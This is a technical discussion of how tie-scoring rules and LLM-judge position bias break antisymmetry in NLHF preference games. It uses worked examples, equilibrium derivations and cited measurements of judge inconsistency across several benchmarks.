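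With both parts present, the policy can cycle without ever settling. In the Condorcet example, each answer beats the next with probability 2/3. If the oracle's only flaw is that an answer beats a copy of itself with probability 1/2 + s, then D is 2s on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. Giving each answer a third of the time is still a symmetric equilibrium if the reference policy does the same. For small steps, a small deviation from this equilibrium grows or shrinks at a rate of s/3 − τ per unit of step size, while K rotates it around the cycle.

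Without a KL penalty, any positive s makes the policies spiral away from the even split, even when s is below 1/6 and the even split is the only symmetric equilibrium. A negative s makes them spiral in towards it, so the last policy converges. Under exact antisymmetry (s = 0), the policies would only circle it. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.008, the even split becomes unstable once s exceeds 0.024, which means the oracle picks the first of two identical answers more than 52.4% of the time.

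In this example, max|D| would have to exceed 0.048 to cause trouble, which is six times the level at which Nash-MD's guarantee stops holding. The thresholds on max|D| allow for the worst case, in which the whole gap pushes in one direction. A gap confined to identical answers has less effect the more widely a policy spreads its probability. Around an even split over n answers, the growth rate is s/n − τ, so exact repeats would hardly matter for a model with thousands of plausible answers to a prompt. The effect of a gap shared by whole groups of similar answers would not shrink in this way, because spreading probability within a group does not change the comparisons between groups.

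## Ties scored as losses, half-wins or wins

A judge that may answer "tie" can produce an antisymmetry gap even if it never contradicts itself. For each pair it has three probabilities, which sum to one: W(y, y') that y wins, W(y', y) that y' wins, and T(y, y') that they tie. (In this section the judge ignores the order of the answers, so T(y, y') = T(y', y).) NLHF needs one number per pair, so the developer has to decide what share s of a win a tie is worth:

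P(y, y') = W(y, y') + s T(y, y')

Adding P(y', y) gives 1 + (2s − 1) T(y, y'), and therefore

D = (2s − 1)T and S = (s − 1/2)T

Counting a tie as half a win makes the oracle antisymmetric at any tie rate T. Scoring ties as losses (s = 0) gives S = −T/2, and scoring them as wins (s = 1) gives S = +T/2. The skew part K is (W(y, y') − W(y', y))/2 under all three rules.

A programmer can choose a rule for ties by accident. Code that records 1 if y won and 0 otherwise scores ties as losses, while code that records 1 if y is at least as good as y' scores them as wins. The choice matters because similar answers tie more often than dissimilar ones, and an answer should always tie with a copy of itself. If every pair tied equally often, the gap between one and the sum of the two scores would be constant, which is harmless.

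### One pair of answers under three rules

Suppose answer a beats answer b 50% of the time, loses 30% and ties 20%, and that identical answers always tie. The calculations below are derivations, as in the previous section, and leave out the KL penalty unless noted.

| A tie counts as | P(a, a) and P(b, b) | P(a, b) | P(b, a) | Symmetric equilibria | Max-min policy and its guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
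| a loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 62.5% a | 37.5% a, wins 18.75% |
| half a win | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | always a | always a, wins 50% |
| a win | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | always a; always b; 37.5% a | 62.5% a, wins 81.25% |

With half-wins, a scores better than b against either opponent, so the equilibrium is always to give a.

When ties count as losses, an answer never wins against a copy of itself. Against an opponent that gives a with probability p, answer a wins 0.5(1 − p) of the time and b wins 0.3p of the time. These rates are equal at p = 0.625, and self-play with small steps ends there, so the trained model gives b 37.5% of the time even though the judge prefers a.

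The max-min policy reverses these proportions. It must guard against an opponent that always gives a, which only b can beat, and one that always gives b, which only a can beat. Since b wins less often, the policy must give b more often to do equally well against both. It then wins 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.5 × 0.375 = 18.75% of the time. If instead each player receives its own win probability, there are also two lopsided equilibria, which two separate learners could reach. In each, one player always gives a and the other always gives b. The player giving b wins 30% of the time and would win nothing by switching to a.

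With ties as wins, always giving a is an equilibrium because a scores 100% against itself and b would score 50% against a. Always giving b is also an equilibrium, since b scores 100% against itself and a would score 70% against b. Self-play ends at a if the starting policy gives a more than 37.5% of the time and at b if it gives a less often. At exactly 37.5% the policy would not change, but any small shift would push it towards a or b. With a weak KL penalty, a model that gives a 30% of the time before training will therefore learn to give b almost always.

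The 62.5% and 37.5% do not depend on how often a and b tie. With ties as losses, a's equilibrium share is W(a, b)/[W(a, b) + W(b, a)], and with ties as wins, the threshold is W(b, a)/[W(a, b) + W(b, a)]. If a won 5% of comparisons, b won 3% and the other 92% were ties, the results would still be 62.5% and 37.5%. They arise because an answer ties with its own copies more often than with the other answer.

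### Rewards for differing and for copying

Scoring ties as losses rewards a player for differing from its opponent, since a matching answer earns nothing, while scoring them as wins rewards copying, since a matching answer can't lose. A model that plays itself and ties at rate t wins (1 − t)/2 of comparisons under the first rule and (1 + t)/2 under the second. It can therefore raise its score by giving more varied answers under the first rule and more uniform answers under the second.

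The choice of how to score ties can be arbitrary, yet change which answers self-play favours. Suppose answers 1 and 3 each win half of their comparisons with each other, and answer 2, a compromise, always ties with both. If ties count as half-wins, all three do equally well. If ties count as losses, answer 2 never wins and self-play removes it, although the judge never preferred another answer to it. If ties count as wins, answer 2 always scores 100% and self-play moves towards it.

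Scoring ties as losses may still preserve the convergence guarantee. Suppose the oracle is a pool of judges, each of whom sorts the answers into groups and declares a tie exactly when two answers are in the same group, as anyone who grades answers from one to ten does. For a difference δ between two policies, δᵀTδ is then the sum of the squared changes in the groups' probabilities, averaged over judges. It can't be negative, so δᵀSδ can't be positive when ties are losses. This is the stable case, in which Nash-MD keeps its original bound even though max|D| = 1 and converges reliably, but to a policy that the scoring rule has distorted. Scoring ties as wins reverses the sign, so the guarantee no longer holds.

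Judges who declare a tie whenever they can't notice a difference may tie answer 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 but still separate 1 from 3, as in the compromise example, so their ties don't sort answers into groups. In that case δᵀTδ is negative for δ proportional to (1, −2, 1), so even scoring ties as losses can be unstable.

The 50% guarantee also fails when ties count as losses. In the 50/30/20 example, no policy can then guarantee a win rate above 18.75%, and the symmetric equilibrium wins only 11.25% of the time against an opponent that always gives a. If ties count as wins in the same example, always giving b scores 50% against a, but a scores 70% against b, so scoring at least half no longer means that no rival is preferred.

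The score can also fall far below half. Suppose a won 90% of comparisons, b won 5% and they tied 5% of the time. With ties counted as wins, b would score 10% against a, yet always giving b would remain an equilibrium. If copies always tie, the same is true of any answer, because a copy scores 100% against it and no rival can score more. But in this example self-play would end at b only if the starting policy gave a less than 5.3% of the time.

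### A clear best answer limits the damage

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two classic extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that predict how often answers tie. In both, each answer has a strength λ = exp(r), where r is its score.

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. With ν ≥ 1,

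- y beats y' with probability λ/(λ + νλ')
- they tie with probability (ν² − 1)λλ' / [(λ + νλ')(λ' + νλ)]

Davidson's model of 1970 keeps the ratio of the two win probabilities at λ/λ', as in Bradley–Terry, and makes the tie probability proportional to their geometric mean. With ν ≥ 0,

- y beats y' with probability λ/(λ + λ' + 2ν√(λλ'))
- they tie with probability 2ν√(λλ')/(λ + λ' + 2ν√(λλ'))

The parameter ν sets the tie rate. Equally strong answers tie half the time if ν = 3 in Rao and Kupper's model or ν = 1 in Davidson's. In Davidson's model with ν = 1, the denominator is (√λ + √λ')². Write Δ = r − r' for the difference in log-strength and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) for the logistic function. Then

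P(y beats y') = σ(Δ/2)²

The tie probability is 2σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2). These are the probabilities one would get from two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, each with half the difference in log-strength, if y had to win both and a split verdict counted as a tie. (Ties that arise because a judge disagrees with itself across the two orders are a separate matter, which comes up later.)

| Δ | stronger answer wins | tie | weaker answer wins |
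|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| 4 | 78% | 21% | 1% |

When ties count as losses, a stronger answer still outscores a weaker one against any distinct rival, because σ(Δ/2)² rises with an answer's own strength. The same is true when ties count as wins, and in Rao and Kupper's model. If the formula also applied to two copies of the same answer, so that they tied only as often as two different answers of equal strength, the strongest answer would be the best reply to every policy under all three scoring rules.

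The scoring rule therefore distorts the equilibrium through copies and near-copies that tie more often than their strength predicts. The distortion is small when one answer has a clear lead. Suppose exact copies always tie and ties count as losses. With two answers, the stronger one's equilibrium share is σ(Δ), which is 88% for Δ = 2 and 98% for Δ = 4. If it faces a very large number of different, equally weak answers, its share drops to about 80% for Δ = 2 and 97% for Δ = 4.

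Like Bradley–Terry, however, neither model can represent a preference cycle, where there is no best answer to limit the damage. An appendix to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* contains an example. Three policies pick a number at random from {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7} respectively, and the larger number wins. Each policy beats the next with probability 5/9, and the third beats the first with the same probability. The paper's formula counts equal numbers as a win. This doesn't affect these results, because the sets share no numbers, but it gives a policy 2/3 against a copy of itself. If players could choose only among these three policies, each policy would therefore be the best reply to itself. With half-wins, the only equilibrium would be to mix all three equally. The next example in the appendix uses a formula that scores ties as 1/2.

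### What happens to ties in preference data

Many datasets contain no ties because developers remove them. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate score model. Chen, Yang and their co-authors observe that DPO data typically includes only clear preferences, and they cite the developers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar responses.

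Dropping ties is a fourth scoring rule, P(y, y') = W(y, y')/[W(y, y') + W(y', y)]. It is antisymmetric for any pair that sometimes has a winner, and it can be set to 1/2 for pairs that always tie. But it doesn't show how weak a preference is. Answer a scores 62.5% against b in the 50/30/20 example, and it would score the same if it won 5% of comparisons, lost 3% and tied 92%. Scoring ties as half-wins would give 60% and 51%.

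Chen, Yang and their co-authors replace the Bradley–Terry model inside DPO with Rao and Kupper's model (DPO-RK) or Davidson's (DPO-D), so that ties can be used instead of dropped. DPO's margin is β times the difference between the two answers' values of log[π(y)/μ(y)], where β corresponds to τ. Both variants widen the margin for a clear pair by raising the modelled probability that the better answer wins. They raise the modelled probability of a tie for a tied pair, which pushes the margin towards zero.

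The experiments covered translation and summarization. For each source sentence, a 7-billion-parameter model generated 32 translations. The researchers used the translations with the highest and lowest automatic quality scores as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to the training data made plain DPO worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same mixture, did about as well as plain DPO trained without ties and stayed closer to the reference policy.

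The researchers also tested whether the trained models could tell ties from clear preferences in new translation pairs. With β = 0.1, the results were:

| Training | Decision rule | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao–Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO-RK, with ties | Rao–Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
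| DPO-D, with ties | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

Plain DPO trained without ties tended to prefer one answer of a tied pair with near certainty. The standard deviation of its margins on tied pairs was 13.2, against 1.3 for DPO-RK and 2.0 for DPO-D. These ties came from automatic scores, and human ties may follow a different pattern. The experiments also did not involve a preference game. They are relevant to NLHF because a model that accounts for ties gives separate probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie, so a developer can deliberately choose to score ties as half-wins.

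Some datasets lack ties because labelers had to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that a labeler who sees no difference picks either answer with equal probability. The recorded probability is then the win probability plus half the tie probability, so forced choice has the same effect as half-wins. (A labeler who picks the first answer when in doubt would break this, which is a case of order bias.)

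Liu, Ge and Zhu regard the effect as a bias, because a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data underestimates differences in score. If Rao and Kupper's model is true with ν = 3, the fitted model estimates a real difference of 1 as about 0.77. This matters to anyone who wants to recover the scores, but it breaks none of NLHF's guarantees, because the payoff there is the win probability itself.

### How common ties are and what they mean

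*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports tie rates from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of pairs had rates above 22.9%. The median was 21.1% for pairs of nearly equal models, and the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575. Ties are thus more common where the margin K is small and S can most easily outweigh it. If ties count as losses or wins, a ten-percentage-point difference in tie rates changes D by 0.1, over ten times the KL strength of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues chose. These rates are averages over many prompts, so individual pairs of answers probably vary more.

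Some ties reflect the coarseness of the judge's scale more than the quality of the answers. *IRPM* (2026) presents a language model that scores each answer separately and declares a tie if the scores are equal. This happened in 8.2% of pairs on average, but averaging eight scores per answer reduced the rate to 0.47%, so most of the ties came from the coarse scale. When measuring accuracy, *IRPM* gives a tie half credit, which is what random tie-breaking would earn on average.

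A tie can also mean that both answers are bad. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gives annotators separate labels for "equally good" and for "both bad / cannot judge". If a judge has only one label for both cases, scoring ties as wins gives full credit to two wrong answers, and scoring them as losses gives no credit to two correct ones. Scoring ties as half-wins avoids both results but still treats a pair of good answers the same as a pair of bad ones.

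If two answers are equally good but one is much longer, a tie trains a preference model to ignore length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses this effect by choosing, from a fixed pool, the ties that most reduce a model's reliance on such irrelevant features.

The choice between dropping ties and labelling them 0.5 may matter little in practice. *RENEW* (2026), which uses comparisons to train models that predict how an environment will change, tested both options in three simple environments and found small, inconsistent effects. In the puzzle game Sokoban, labelling ties 0.5 instead of dropping them lowered the baseline's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised RENEW's from 0.078 to 0.085, and the confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. Both options are antisymmetric, so these results are not evidence about the effects of scoring ties as losses or wins.

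### Margins and winning votes

Voting theorists have long faced the same choice, since voters may be indifferent between two candidates. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists several ways to measure the strength of a pairwise victory. The *margin* is the number of voters who prefer the winner minus the number who prefer the loser, so indifferent voters don't affect it. The *ratio* is the first number divided by the second. *Winning votes* ranks victories first by how many voters prefer the winner.

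These measures can disagree. Suppose one candidate wins 50 to 30, with 20 voters indifferent, and another wins 45 to 15, with 40 indifferent. The 45–15 victory is stronger by margin (30 against 20) and by ratio (3 against 1.7), but the 50–30 victory is stronger by winning votes. Schulze notes that if every voter ranks all candidates strictly, all measures that respond sensibly to votes agree. Strict ranking is the counterpart of antisymmetry, because it makes the two vote counts for every pair add up to the same total.

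Scoring ties as half-wins corresponds to margins, since P − 1/2 is half the margin as a share of voters. Dropping ties corresponds to ratios. Scoring ties as losses resembles winning votes, as both rely on the winner's support. Winning votes treats every victory as stronger than every tie or defeat, so indifferent voters can change a victory's strength but can't turn it into a defeat. A preference game with ties as losses lacks this safeguard because it averages the 50% that a scores against b with the 0% that a scores against itself.

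A principled argument for margins also comes from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), which studies how a group should rank lotteries over alternatives. The paper requires the ranking to respect unanimous preferences, treat all voters equally, and ignore alternatives that are not on offer. Under its conditions on individual preferences, the only rule that meets these requirements compares lotteries by the matrix of majority margins. In this matrix, entry (b, a) is the negative of entry (a, b), and an indifferent voter adds zero to both.

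In one example, 100 delegates choose among four budgets, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The minimax theorem guarantees a lottery over the budgets that the group likes at least as much as any other. Here, that lottery gives A and B probability 1/6 each and C probability 2/3. When ties count as half-wins, an NLHF equilibrium is such a lottery. The argument doesn't cover ties scored as losses or wins, because the payoffs then depend on more than the margins.

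### Pulling similar answers towards one half

A judge without a tie option can have the opposite problem. In their work on S-SPPO, Chen and colleagues found that PairRM, a small preference model that serves as the oracle in SPPO, often gave near-certain verdicts on answers with almost the same meaning. S-SPPO corrects this with a text encoder, which converts each answer into a vector. If c(y, y') is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with negative values set to zero, the adjusted preference is

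P_c(y, y') = 1/2 + [1 − c(y, y')] · [P(y, y') − 1/2]

The similarity is the same in both orders, so the adjusted probabilities for a pair sum to 1 + (1 − c)D. If D is zero, they sum to 1, which is the lemma Chen and colleagues prove. The formula also shrinks an existing gap and removes it for identical answers.

That would be enough to fix the 50/30/20 example. With ties as losses and c(a, b) = 0, copies score 1/2 against each other, P_c(a, b) is 0.5 and P_c(b, a) is 0.3. With ties as wins, P_c(a, b) is 0.7 and P_c(b, a) is 0.5. In both cases, self-play ends at a from any start where a has nonzero probability, and the same holds for any similarity below 1.

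The training procedure is cruder than the formula. For each prompt, the model writes five answers. The algorithm computes each answer's average win rate against the sample, picks the best and worst answers, and scales both win rates towards 1/2 according to how similar the two answers are. The lemma doesn't cover this shortcut, because it scales an average by one similarity instead of scaling each comparison by its own. S-SPPO also adds a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart.

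Chen and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They report win rates adjusted for answer length. With GPT-4 as the judge, three rounds of training brought Llama-3-8B to 40.95%, against 38.77% for SPPO, and Mistral-7B to 30.84%, against 28.53%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they also tested each component on Llama-3-8B:

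| Training | Adjusted win rate after three rounds |
|---|---|
| SPPO | 44.79% |
| with the pull towards 1/2 only | 46.16% |
| with the representation penalty only | 45.20% |
| with both (S-SPPO) | 47.46% |

The pull towards 1/2 alone thus added about 1.4 points. This modest gain comes from an oracle that reports no ties, so it doesn't show how well the method would repair a tie rule.

The method also depends on the encoder, which may represent two mathematical solutions that differ by a minus sign almost identically even though only one is correct. Chen and colleagues point out that the adjustment can weaken the training signal in such cases but can't reverse it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B scored 78.9% after S-SPPO and 78.2% after SPPO.

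## A judge that favours the first or second answer

When two answers are close in quality, a judge that can't declare a tie may choose between them by position. The effect on training depends on where the developer puts the policy's answer. If it always comes first, the payoff of the game is the judge's output probability, P(y, y') = J(y, y'). Choosing the first answer in every close call then has the same effect as scoring ties as wins for the policy, and choosing the second has the same effect as scoring them as losses.

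If the policy's answer always comes second, its win probability is P(y, y') = 1 − J(y', y). The two values for a pair then add up to 1 − [J(y, y') + J(y', y) − 1], so the antisymmetry gap has the same size as when the policy's answer comes first, but the opposite sign. The same judge can therefore produce either kind of game, depending on the position of the policy's answer.

In self-play, both answers come from the same model, and "the policy's answer" means the one whose win rate the update estimates. J is the table of win rates a program would produce if it always put the row's answer first in the prompt. The calculations below assume a fixed order like this. A later section covers repairs that swap or shuffle the answers, which changes the payoff.

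### What a swap test measures

To measure order bias, researchers usually show a judge each pair twice, once in each order. If there are no ties and the two queries are independent, the judge picks the first position both times with probability J(a, b)J(b, a), and the second position both times with probability [1 − J(a, b)][1 − J(b, a)]. The difference between these is

J(a, b) + J(b, a) − 1 = D(a, b)

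The share of pairs on which the judge picks "first" both times, minus the share on which it picks "second" both times, estimates the average gap for a policy whose answer comes first.

Most papers instead report the sum of the two shares, as an inconsistency rate. This rate is at least as large as the size of the average gap, and may be much larger. For example, a judge that tosses a coin for every verdict picks the same position twice on half of all pairs, yet its D is zero everywhere.

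### Published rates and their definitions

Published rates run from under 10% of pairs to over 75%. The definitions differ too much for an average to mean anything.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs of answers, the inconsistency rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The judges could declare ties, and a pair counted as consistent only if swapping the answers exactly reversed the verdict, so a tie in one order and a preference in the other counted as inconsistent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also picks up random variation between queries.

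In *LLMAdBench*, a study of advertising, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested judges in a stricter setting. They gave eight frontier models pairs of responses that contained the same answer and an advertisement for the same product, placed at different points in the text. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly, and could reply "tie". When the order of the responses was swapped, a consistent judge would change A to B, change B to A and keep a tie. On average, 31.4% of verdicts failed this test, and the most stable judge failed on 24.4%. The average was 28.9% when the advertisement was labelled "sponsored" and 33.9% when it was not. Some of these failures are ties that became preferences, so the judges reversed themselves less often than the totals suggest.

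For long documents, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used a narrower definition, in which a pair is inconsistent if the judge picks the same displayed position in both orders. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so their rates come closer to the average size of D. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on 55.6% of pairs in a set of medical reviews and 46.0% in a set of creative writing. Across eight judges and both datasets, rates ranged from 10.6% (Kimi-K2.6) to 78.7% (GPT-4o-mini), both on creative writing. They don't report which position each judge favoured, so the sign of D is unknown.

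Scoring one answer at a time does not remove all order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that reordering the score options in a grading rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. But if the rubric order stays the same, each answer's score is fixed before any comparison, so this bias may change which answer wins without violating antisymmetry.

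### Close pairs and changing directions

Judges are inconsistent more often when the two answers are similar in quality. SAGE has an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from a single model. Gemini-2.5-Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3% and 43.6%. Human annotators were inconsistent on 14.5% and 33.2%, but different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people. Self-play resembles the hard set because every answer comes from the model being trained.

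Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured closeness directly. They used 200 school reading passages from CLEAR and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, two collections that already had human ratings. Six judges compared each pair in both orders. On CLEAR, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter.

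They argue that flips on close pairs do little harm, because confusing two nearly equal texts barely changes a ranking. Their data support this. Across twelve combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the furthest pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, while the correlation for the closest pairs was 0.25 and not statistically significant. But the argument applies to ranking fixed texts with a judge that sees both orders. In a game with a fixed order, flips towards one position don't cancel out. These flips shift an answer's score against its near-copies relative to its score against other answers, and that kind of gap can make self-play unstable.

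Brocai and Becker also report how often an inconsistent judge chose the first position, so we can calculate the average gap. If the judge is inconsistent on a share f of pairs, and picks the first position in both orders on a share q of those, the average of D is f(2q − 1).

| Judge | Inconsistent, CLEAR | Of which "first" twice | Average D | Inconsistent, ASAP | Of which "first" twice | Average D |
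|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22% | 61% | +0.05 | 21% | 21% | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 97% | +0.19 | 27% | 3% | −0.25 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21% | 89% | +0.16 | 22% | 2% | −0.21 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 16% | 89% | +0.12 | 17% | 2% | −0.16 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 100% | +0.78 | 66% | 100% | +0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 99% | +0.24 | 16% | 86% | +0.12 |

Random flips would divide about evenly between the two positions. All of these judges except GPT-5.4-nano flipped overwhelmingly towards one position, so most of their inconsistency is bias. The inconsistency rate also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the gap. On CLEAR, GPT-5.4-nano was slightly more inconsistent than GPT-5.4-mini, but its average D was only a quarter as large.

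Four of the six judges favoured the first position on one collection and the second on the other. A developer therefore can't measure the direction of a judge's bias once and assume it holds for every prompt.

### A constant bonus

The simplest model of order bias adds a fixed probability b to the first answer's chance of winning:

J(y, y') = 1/2 + K(y, y') + b

The gap is then D = 2b for every pair, and a constant gap leaves every best reply unchanged. With b = 0.1, a policy whose answer comes first wins 60% of comparisons against a copy of itself. This could mislead a developer who tracks win rates against an earlier version of the model, since a 60% win rate would mean no progress.

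A judge that always picks the first answer also fits this form, with b = 1/2 and K = 0. The only reason it does not damage the equilibrium is that it provides no information, so training would leave the policy unchanged.

However, a constant bonus is at best an approximation for pairs with similar margins. If an answer should win 95% of the time, adding 0.1 gives a probability above one. A constant bonus would also produce the same average gap for close pairs as for pairs where one answer is clearly better, contrary to the pattern in SAGE and in Brocai and Becker's data.

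### A bonus that depends on the answer

Now let the bonus depend on which answer is in the first position. Write K₀ for the honest margin, the one that the judge would report without order bias, and c(y) for the bonus that answer y receives when it comes first:

J(y, y') = 1/2 + K₀(y, y') + c(y)

The gap between one and the sum of the judge's two answers is c(y) + c(y'), with a separate term for each response. Because the gap separates this way, self-play still converges, but c(y) acts as a hidden reward that can reverse the result of training.

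For example, a short answer might be one that should beat a long one 52% of the time, while the judge adds 0.03 to the short answer's win probability when it comes first and 0.07 to the long answer's when that comes first.

| First answer | against short | against long |
|---|---|---|
| short | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| long | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The long answer now does better than the short one by 0.02 against either opponent, whereas under honest judging it would do worse by 0.02. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the KL strength is 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues chose, the trained model gives the long answer exp(0.02/0.008) ≈ 12 times as often as the short one. With an honest judge, it would give the short answer about 12 times as often as the long one.

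Training ends at the honest equilibrium if the developer puts the policy's answer second. The policy's payoff is then 1/2 + K₀(y, y') − c(y'), and the bonus c(y') belongs to the opponent's answer, which the policy can't influence. This works only if the bonus depends on the first answer alone. If the judge instead penalised long answers in the second position, training would be distorted when the policy's answer came second but not when it came first.

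In this example, the two entries for the mixed pair are both 0.55, so a judge that saw both orders would rate the two answers equally. Averaging removes only half of the bonus, because the other half is in the skew part K and looks like a real preference for length.

I don't know how often judges behave like this. Xu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shi and co-authors in which order bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between two answers but not on the difference in length. The bonus could also depend on style, formatting or any other feature that a judge weighs differently in the two positions.

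### A bonus on the log-odds

A third model fits the concentration in close pairs. Let d(y, y') be the honest margin on the log-odds scale, so that an unbiased judge picks y with probability σ(d), and d changes sign when the answers trade places. Order bias adds a constant b inside the logistic function:

J(y, y') = σ(d + b)

Ai and colleagues use a version of this model with ties to estimate which advertisement positions people prefer. It multiplies the strength of the first-shown answer by a constant factor, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. The gap is

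D = σ(d + b) + σ(−d + b) − 1 = σ(d + b) − σ(d − b)

For b = 1 it shrinks quickly as the margin grows:

| Honest margin d | Stronger answer wins, unbiased judge | Stronger answer wins when first | Weaker answer wins when first | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 27% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 5% | 0.04 |

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) estimated such a bonus for three judges in *BayesJudge*. They showed each judge pairs of news summaries in both orders and fitted a model that separates the difference between the summaries (d) from the effect of position (b). They argue for using both orders because the log-odds from one order give only the sum d + b. The reversed order gives d − b for the same answer, and half the difference between the two is b.

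Their coefficient β is half of b as defined here. On this scale the estimates are −0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, −1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.70 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. All three favour the second answer. Given two equally good summaries and leaving ties aside, the fitted model has DeepSeek-V4-Flash pick the first 45% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 24% and Claude-Haiku-4.5 less than 1%. The raw counts agree: of the 908 pairs on which Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave mismatched verdicts, it chose the second position twice on 794 and the first position twice on one. (The rest fit neither pattern.)

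These values may not carry over to other tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost neutral on summaries but picked the same position twice on 62.0% of the creative-writing pairs in the long-form benchmark. The judges ran at temperature 0, so each query had a nearly fixed outcome. The fitted curve therefore describes how verdicts vary across pairs more than how the verdict on one pair would vary if the query were repeated.

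### When one quality score explains the margins

A log-odds bonus does not produce a separable gap. With b = 1 and two answers whose margin is 2, D is 0.46 for each answer against a copy of itself and 0.22 for the two answers against each other in either order. These pairs of values sum to 0.92 and 0.44, but separability requires the sums to be equal. Gaps that are not separable can destroy uniqueness or convergence, depending on the underlying preferences.

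Suppose a single score r determines every margin, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so that d(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'). Then

J(y, y') = σ[r(y) − r(y') + b]

For any fixed opponent y', this rises with r(y), whatever b is. The answer with the highest score therefore does better than every other answer against any opponent. It is the only equilibrium when there is no KL penalty, and the exponential update reaches it from any starting policy that gives it some probability. A large gap does not harm the outcome in this case.

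A strong bias still weakens the signal, because the logistic curve is nearly flat far from zero. In one example, two answers have a margin of 1, so the better one should win 73% of the time. The reference policy gives both equally often, and the KL strength is 0.008. With an unbiased judge, the better answer has an advantage of 0.23 against either opponent. The KL penalty is small by comparison, so the trained model almost always gives the better answer.

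With the estimate for Claude-Haiku-4.5, b = −4.7, the advantage falls to 0.006 against the better answer and 0.015 against the worse one. The model then gives the better answer only 74% of the time if the policy's answer comes first, and 85% if it comes second. (Here J is a probability, not a fixed verdict.) The ranking stays the same, but the previously negligible KL penalty now determines much of the result.

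### Rock-paper-scissors with a biased judge

Preference cycles remove the protection that a single score gives against position bias. For example, suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next by a log-odds margin of 2, or 88% of the time under an unbiased judge. The policy's answer is shown first, and the judge adds a bonus b to its log-odds of winning.

| Bonus b | Against a copy | Against the answer it beats | Against the answer that beats it |
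|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

Every answer earns the same score against a policy that gives each answer a third of the time, because it is equally likely to face each kind of opponent. This even split is therefore a symmetric equilibrium for any b, even with a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. Changing b only changes the even split's win rate, which is 65% when b = 1 and 35% when b = −1.

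Its stability does depend on b. Let δ be a small deviation from the even split, so that its entries sum to zero. All diagonal entries of the symmetric part S are equal to σ(b) − 1/2, and all other entries are equal to [σ(b + d) + σ(b − d)]/2 − 1/2. Multiplying S by δ therefore gives gδ, where

g = σ(b) − [σ(b + d) + σ(b − d)]/2

As in the earlier Condorcet example, which had s in place of g, K only turns the deviation around the cycle. A step of size η adds ηgδ to the answers' log-probabilities, and so ηgδ/3 to the probabilities themselves, while the KL penalty takes away ητδ. For small steps, the deviation thus grows at a rate of

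g/3 − τ

per unit of step size. With d = 2, g is +0.12 for b = 1, zero for b = 0 and −0.12 for b = −1.

When b = 1 and there is no penalty, self-play spirals outwards. The first row of the table shows why. Copying the opponent's answer already scores 0.73, so beating it adds only 0.22, while losing to it subtracts 0.46. Matching the opponent is therefore safer than differing from it, which favours whichever answer is already common. Near the even split, the deviation from it grows by a factor of about 3.6 with each lap around the cycle.

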